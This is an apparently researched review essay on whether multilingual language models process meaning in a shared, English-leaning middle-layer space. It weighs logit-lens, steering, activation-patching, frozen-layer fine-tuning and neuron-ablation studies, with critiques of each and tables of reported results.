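Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a model places inputs with similar meanings near each other in a shared space, whatever language they are in. They extend this claim to computer code, arithmetic, images and sound. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates information from the different senses. They also propose that the model's dominant training language anchors the space, so researchers can use the logit lens to read it in that language.

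They first compared 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models. Translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This was also true of BLOOM, which has no dominant language. They then gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia texts. From layers 17 to 31, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word.

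To test whether the model uses this space, they changed its hidden states. They subtracted the hidden state of "Bad" at a middle layer from that of "Good", or the reverse, to get a steering vector, and added a multiple of it to the hidden states at the start of a Spanish or Chinese text. Llama-3 then continued the text in a more positive or negative tone, depending on the sign of the multiple. The English words worked about as well as "Bueno" and "Malo" or their Chinese equivalents. The texts were usually about as fluent and relevant as without steering.

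The two steering vectors are equally effective, which is good evidence that the later layers treat the English and Spanish versions of "good" alike. This result doesn't show that the shared representation is English, because the vectors would also be equally effective in a language-neutral space.

In another experiment, the model had to complete sums such as "4=1+". The researchers added the difference between the vectors for the English words "two" and "three" to the hidden state at the plus sign. When they added it at high strength, the model wrote "2" and then "+1" in more than 90% of 846 cases. This shows that a direction taken from English words can change which numeral the model writes. Wu and colleagues argue that the change also affected the model's reasoning, since the model repaired the sum. But once the model has written "4=1+2", it can use that text to work out the missing 1.

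### The case for an English-leaning middle

Schut, Gal and Farquhar argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models choose the important words of a sentence in a representation space close to English. They had each of four models write 720 sentences and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. The Mandarin figures are the cleanest because Dutch words such as "water" are spelled the same in English and would count automatically. Nouns and verbs usually appeared in English first, but words such as "the" and "of" seldom did in Aya and Llama.

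Their steering experiment doesn't rely on the lens. They built steering vectors for 72 topic words, such as "animal", from example sentences in five languages, and used them to try to make the models write about those topics. A second steering vector pushed the output towards the desired language. English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that all languages should work about equally well in a neutral space.

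The result is harder to explain away than the English words under the lens, but it may have another cause. The experiment used only ten sentences per word in each language. If a model has seen far more English than Dutch, its English hidden states may be less noisy, and ten English sentences may give a better estimate of a language-neutral direction than ten Dutch ones. Comparing vectors built from ten Dutch sentences with vectors built from several hundred would test this. If noise is the reason, the English advantage should shrink with more sentences.

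They also mixed the hidden states of a question about a capital city in two languages. The model's accuracy with the mixed states usually fell between its accuracies in the two languages alone, which suggests that both sets of hidden states represent the same fact and differ mainly in language. The mixed states tended to produce English answers.

### How the lean changes with the training data

If the middle layers lean towards English only because English dominates the training text, training on a different mix of languages should change that. Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, fits this prediction. When Wu and colleagues gave it English text, the lens showed mostly Chinese in the middle layers and English at the end. BLOOM showed no clear language in the middle, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

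Models for Japanese show intermediate cases. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compares Llama with Swallow, which was trained further on Japanese, and LLM-jp, which was trained on English and Japanese. When the models had to produce a Japanese word, Llama's middle layers favoured English, while Swallow's also gave Japanese a noticeable probability. LLM-jp's middle layers showed almost no English when it repeated a Japanese word or filled a gap in a Japanese sentence.

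*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applies the lens to the first token of a model's reasoning and finds that Qwen-3 shifts to English at an earlier layer than Swallow does. The analysis could separate only English from other tokens, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. Its authors call the lens suggestive rather than causal evidence.

These models differ in much more than their languages, so Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained four 12-layer models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% to 20% across the models, and the other four languages made up the rest in equal shares. They trained another model on those four languages without English. All the models used tokenizers trained on equal amounts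 of each language.

The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders, networks that approximate a model's feed-forward steps with sparse features. Each feature takes the hidden state at one layer as input and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activity across the five languages, divided by the maximum possible entropy. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in exactly two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

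In every 12-layer model, the average score rose towards the middle and fell near the output. The model trained without English had the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Since the researchers controlled the training data, this is the best evidence that shared middle layers do not require English. But they trained only one model per mixture, and the models are small, at about 178 million parameters.

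A set of four-layer models did not show the rise and fall. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a certain model size. But these models were also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, which could also explain the result.

Increasing the share of English still raised the overlap between the other languages' features and English features, from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%. If they all passed through English as a hub, one would expect them to overlap most with English.

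### The case for a neutral middle

Shani and Basirat looked for a dominant language without using the logit lens. They passed 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages through BLOOM and another multilingual model, mGPT, and treated each language's tokens at each layer as a cloud of points. If English dominated the middle layers, tokens from other languages should often fall in the English cloud. The languages overlapped more in the middle layers, but the tokens that fell in another language's cloud were spread over several languages. In one of the models, at most 4.8% of any other language's tokens fell in the English cloud.

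Up to 35% of another language's tokens fell into the Hindi cloud, though nobody has proposed that these models think in Hindi. Tokens can fall into a broad cloud for reasons unrelated to translation. The method also kept only the principal components that held 98% of the variance, which left just two dimensions in Holmström and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B. English made up only about 30% of BLOOM's training text, so a weak lean towards English in BLOOM is compatible with a strong one in Llama.

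### Copying hidden states between prompts

A more direct test is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. They copied the last token's hidden state from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time.

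Such a state could contain the meaning of the sentence, an instruction to write in a certain language, or both. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers also copied the state from a different sentence and the average of the states from many sentences. Neither contains the meaning of the sentence the model has to translate.

In six of the comparisons, the successful run translated into English and the failing run into another language. Copying had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16 the output switched to English, and its overlap with the correct English translation rose by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale. Copying the state from a different sentence gave exactly the same improvement. The state from the right sentence did not do better until layer 17.

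Reading-comprehension questions with four options gave a sharper result. The researchers chose questions that the model answered wrongly in one language and correctly in another:

| State copied into the failing run | Accuracy at layer 16 | Accuracy at layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| From the same question in the other language | 22% | 71% |
| From a different question | About chance (25%) | About chance (25%) |

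A hidden state from one language can therefore supply the right answer in another, so the later layers use content that the two languages share. It is less clear at which layer the meaning of the passage first appears, because the experiment changed only the last token. The meaning may have been present at earlier tokens many layers before attention brought it to the last one.

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model starts with English as a default and settles on another target language only around layer 24. The jump at layer 16 is weak evidence for this by itself, because the successful prompts in those comparisons had English as the target language. The gap between layers 16 and 24 is stronger evidence, since a model with no default language would not be expected to settle on English earlier than on Swedish. The same order appeared in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, at different layers.

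A default like this can also reconcile the two readings. In the work by Harrasse and colleagues, dominant languages had fewer features that were active throughout a text, as if English needed less of a signal than the other languages. The flower example works the same way. The middle layers could hold content in a form that all the languages share, and a model trained mostly on English would still turn it into English unless there was a signal for another language. The steering results by Schut and colleagues are the main evidence against this account, unless noise explains them.

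### Fine-tuning with the first 12 layers frozen

To study whether this arrangement helps a model solve problems, Wilie and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B on mathematics problems in a single language. They did this separately for ten languages and tested each model on all 11 languages of MGSM.

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered ILO, the researchers' score for how many languages surround a sentence. The drop began by layer 4 in Llama and layer 6 in Gemma, and ILO stayed below its original level in all later layers. In a second version, the researchers froze the first 12 layers, the token vectors, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, so training could not change them. ILO then stayed close to its original level at every layer.

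Part of this result follows from the setup. If the token vectors and the first 12 blocks don't change, neither do the hidden states up to layer 12 or the ILO computed from them. Only the results from the later layers are informative, and they show that training those layers on one language need not separate the other languages.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B after training on English problems:

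| Test language | Before training | All layers trained | First 12 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.6% | 43.2% | 46.8% |
| German | 16.0% | 37.2% | 35.2% |
| Russian | 14.0% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| Thai | 12.0% | 14.4% | 24.0% |
| Swahili | 7.2% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| Bengali | 11.6% | 6.4% | 20.4% |
| Telugu | 0.0% | 2.4% | 16.4% |

Ordinary training on English made the model worse at Bengali, while training with frozen layers made it better. With 250 problems per language, differences of a few points could be chance, but for all ten training languages, freezing raised the average accuracy in the other languages, by 2.7 to 7.8 points in Llama and 5.1 to 11.4 points in Gemma.

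#### Whether alignment caused the gain

Wilie and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on preserving the alignment between languages. The benefit of freezing was specific to languages other than the training language, where accuracy fell by 0.4 points on average over the ten Llama models. If freezing only protected a model from overfitting, it should have helped in the training language too. The result supports the researchers' view that the early layers hold something the model needs for the other languages.

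Training on English alone may damage the early layers' ability to assemble words from tokens, rather than alignment. Telugu and Bengali words often consist of many small pieces, and English text doesn't train the model to assemble them. The model would then understand Telugu less well, and its Telugu vectors would also move away from those of other languages. Lower ILO and lower accuracy would share a cause, rather than one causing the other.

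The researchers also tried freezing 4, 8 or 16 layers, but freezing 12 gave the largest average improvement. Freezing 16 protects the original hidden states in four more layers but gave a smaller gain, so protecting more of the alignment is not always better, perhaps because too few layers remain free to learn mathematics. If the researchers chose the best of the four settings using the same test problems, the reported gain is somewhat optimistic.

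A fairer comparison would freeze 12 layers elsewhere in the model, such as the last 12. If that helped just as much, the early layers would have no special role. To test alignment itself, one could train all the layers but add a penalty whenever the representations of translations move apart. The control would apply an equally strong penalty to movements that leave the distances between translations unchanged.

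### Transfer neurons

Tezuka and Inoue tried to find the parts of a model that bring languages together. Their PCA plots of LLaMA3-8B cover English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. The languages start apart, move closer together towards the middle layers and separate again at the end. Dutch and Italian stay close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean remain partly separate from the others even in the middle layers.

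Their hypothesis is that certain feed-forward neurons move the hidden states between these regions. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector $v_i$, multiplied by its activation $\alpha_i$, to the hidden state. Tezuka and Inoue scored each neuron by how much this addition, on its own, turns the hidden state towards a target centroid $C$:

$$\text{Score}_i = \text{average of } \cos(h + \alpha_i v_i,\, C) - \cos(h,\, C)$$

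Suppose the hidden state is (1, 3) and the target centroid is (3, 3), so their cosine similarity is 0.89. A neuron that adds (1, 0) moves the state to (2, 3) and raises the similarity to 0.98, so its score for that sentence is the increase, 0.09. In layers 1 to 20, the target was the mean of the English and foreign-language vectors, which stood for the shared region. In layers 21 to 32, it was the centroid of the foreign language.

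The researchers then set the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons from the early group to zero, which is 0.2% of all neurons in the model. Normally, translations are more similar to each other than unrelated sentences are. Without these neurons, that difference shrank sharply. Removing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Answers to factual questions also got worse. The table covers questions that the model had answered fairly well, and the score measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

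| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without the transfer neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The neurons clearly matter, but Dutch and Italian lost far more than Japanese and Korean, which doesn't fit the explanation well. If the answers got worse because the hidden states could no longer reach the shared region, Japanese and Korean should suffer most, since they have the longest way to go. The removal also disturbed the arrangement of Dutch and Italian less. Translations in these two languages remained more similar than unrelated sentences, which the researchers attribute to the languages' closeness to English.

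The neurons may therefore have another function that the model needs to answer questions. Removing random neurons is also a weak control, because many neurons add very little to the hidden state. A better control would remove 1,000 neurons that add equally large vectors in other directions. The study also can't settle the dispute about English, because its definition of the shared region already includes English.

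### Editing the language directions

If the language information in the middle layers only interferes with reasoning, weakening it should improve the answers. Punglia and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using the directions they had estimated from translated mathematics problems. While the model processed the text of a problem, they weakened the hidden states along these directions in the middle layers and strengthened them in the late layers. They tried 37 versions of this edit on the 11 languages of MGSM.

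They counted correct answers in two ways. Accuracy covers only the number at the end. Joint accuracy also requires the answer to be in the language of the problem. The table shows the model without an edit and the two versions that did best on each count:

| Edit | Accuracy | Answers in the requested language | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
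| One direction | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

With ten directions, accuracy rose by about three points, but about 12% of all answers were correct but in the wrong language. Someone who needed a Thai answer to a Thai question would have been better off without the edit. Of the 37 versions, 12 raised accuracy and only three raised joint accuracy. The best of the three gained 1.6 points, but the researchers chose it using the same problems on which they measured the gain, so it needs confirmation on new ones.

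The model may have scored higher because it finished more of its answers, rather than because it reasoned better. It had to finish within 512 tokens, and without an edit 78.8% of its Telugu answers and 36.8% of its Bengali answers reached this limit. English usually needs fewer tokens for the same content, so switching to English may have helped the model finish.

Changing the prompt had a similar effect without changing any hidden states directly. Punglia and colleagues kept each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the answer cue in English or Chinese. With English, accuracy in nine other languages rose by 1.8 points, and the share of answers in the requested language fell by 65 points. With Chinese, accuracy rose by 3.4 points and that share fell by 95 points. The hidden-state edit may therefore help by pushing the model into a language it handles better, rather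 than by removing noise from a shared reasoning process.

Punglia and colleagues caution that their results do not refute those of Zhao and colleagues, who introduced this kind of edit. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the strength of the edit separately for each language and reported small gains in accuracy and in the share of answers in the requested language.

Changing the estimated directions changed the language of the answers, so the model uses at least some of the language information they contain. The middle layers alone may not explain the effect, because every version of the experiment also edited the late layers. Editing each group of layers separately would show whether editing the middle ones is enough to change the language.
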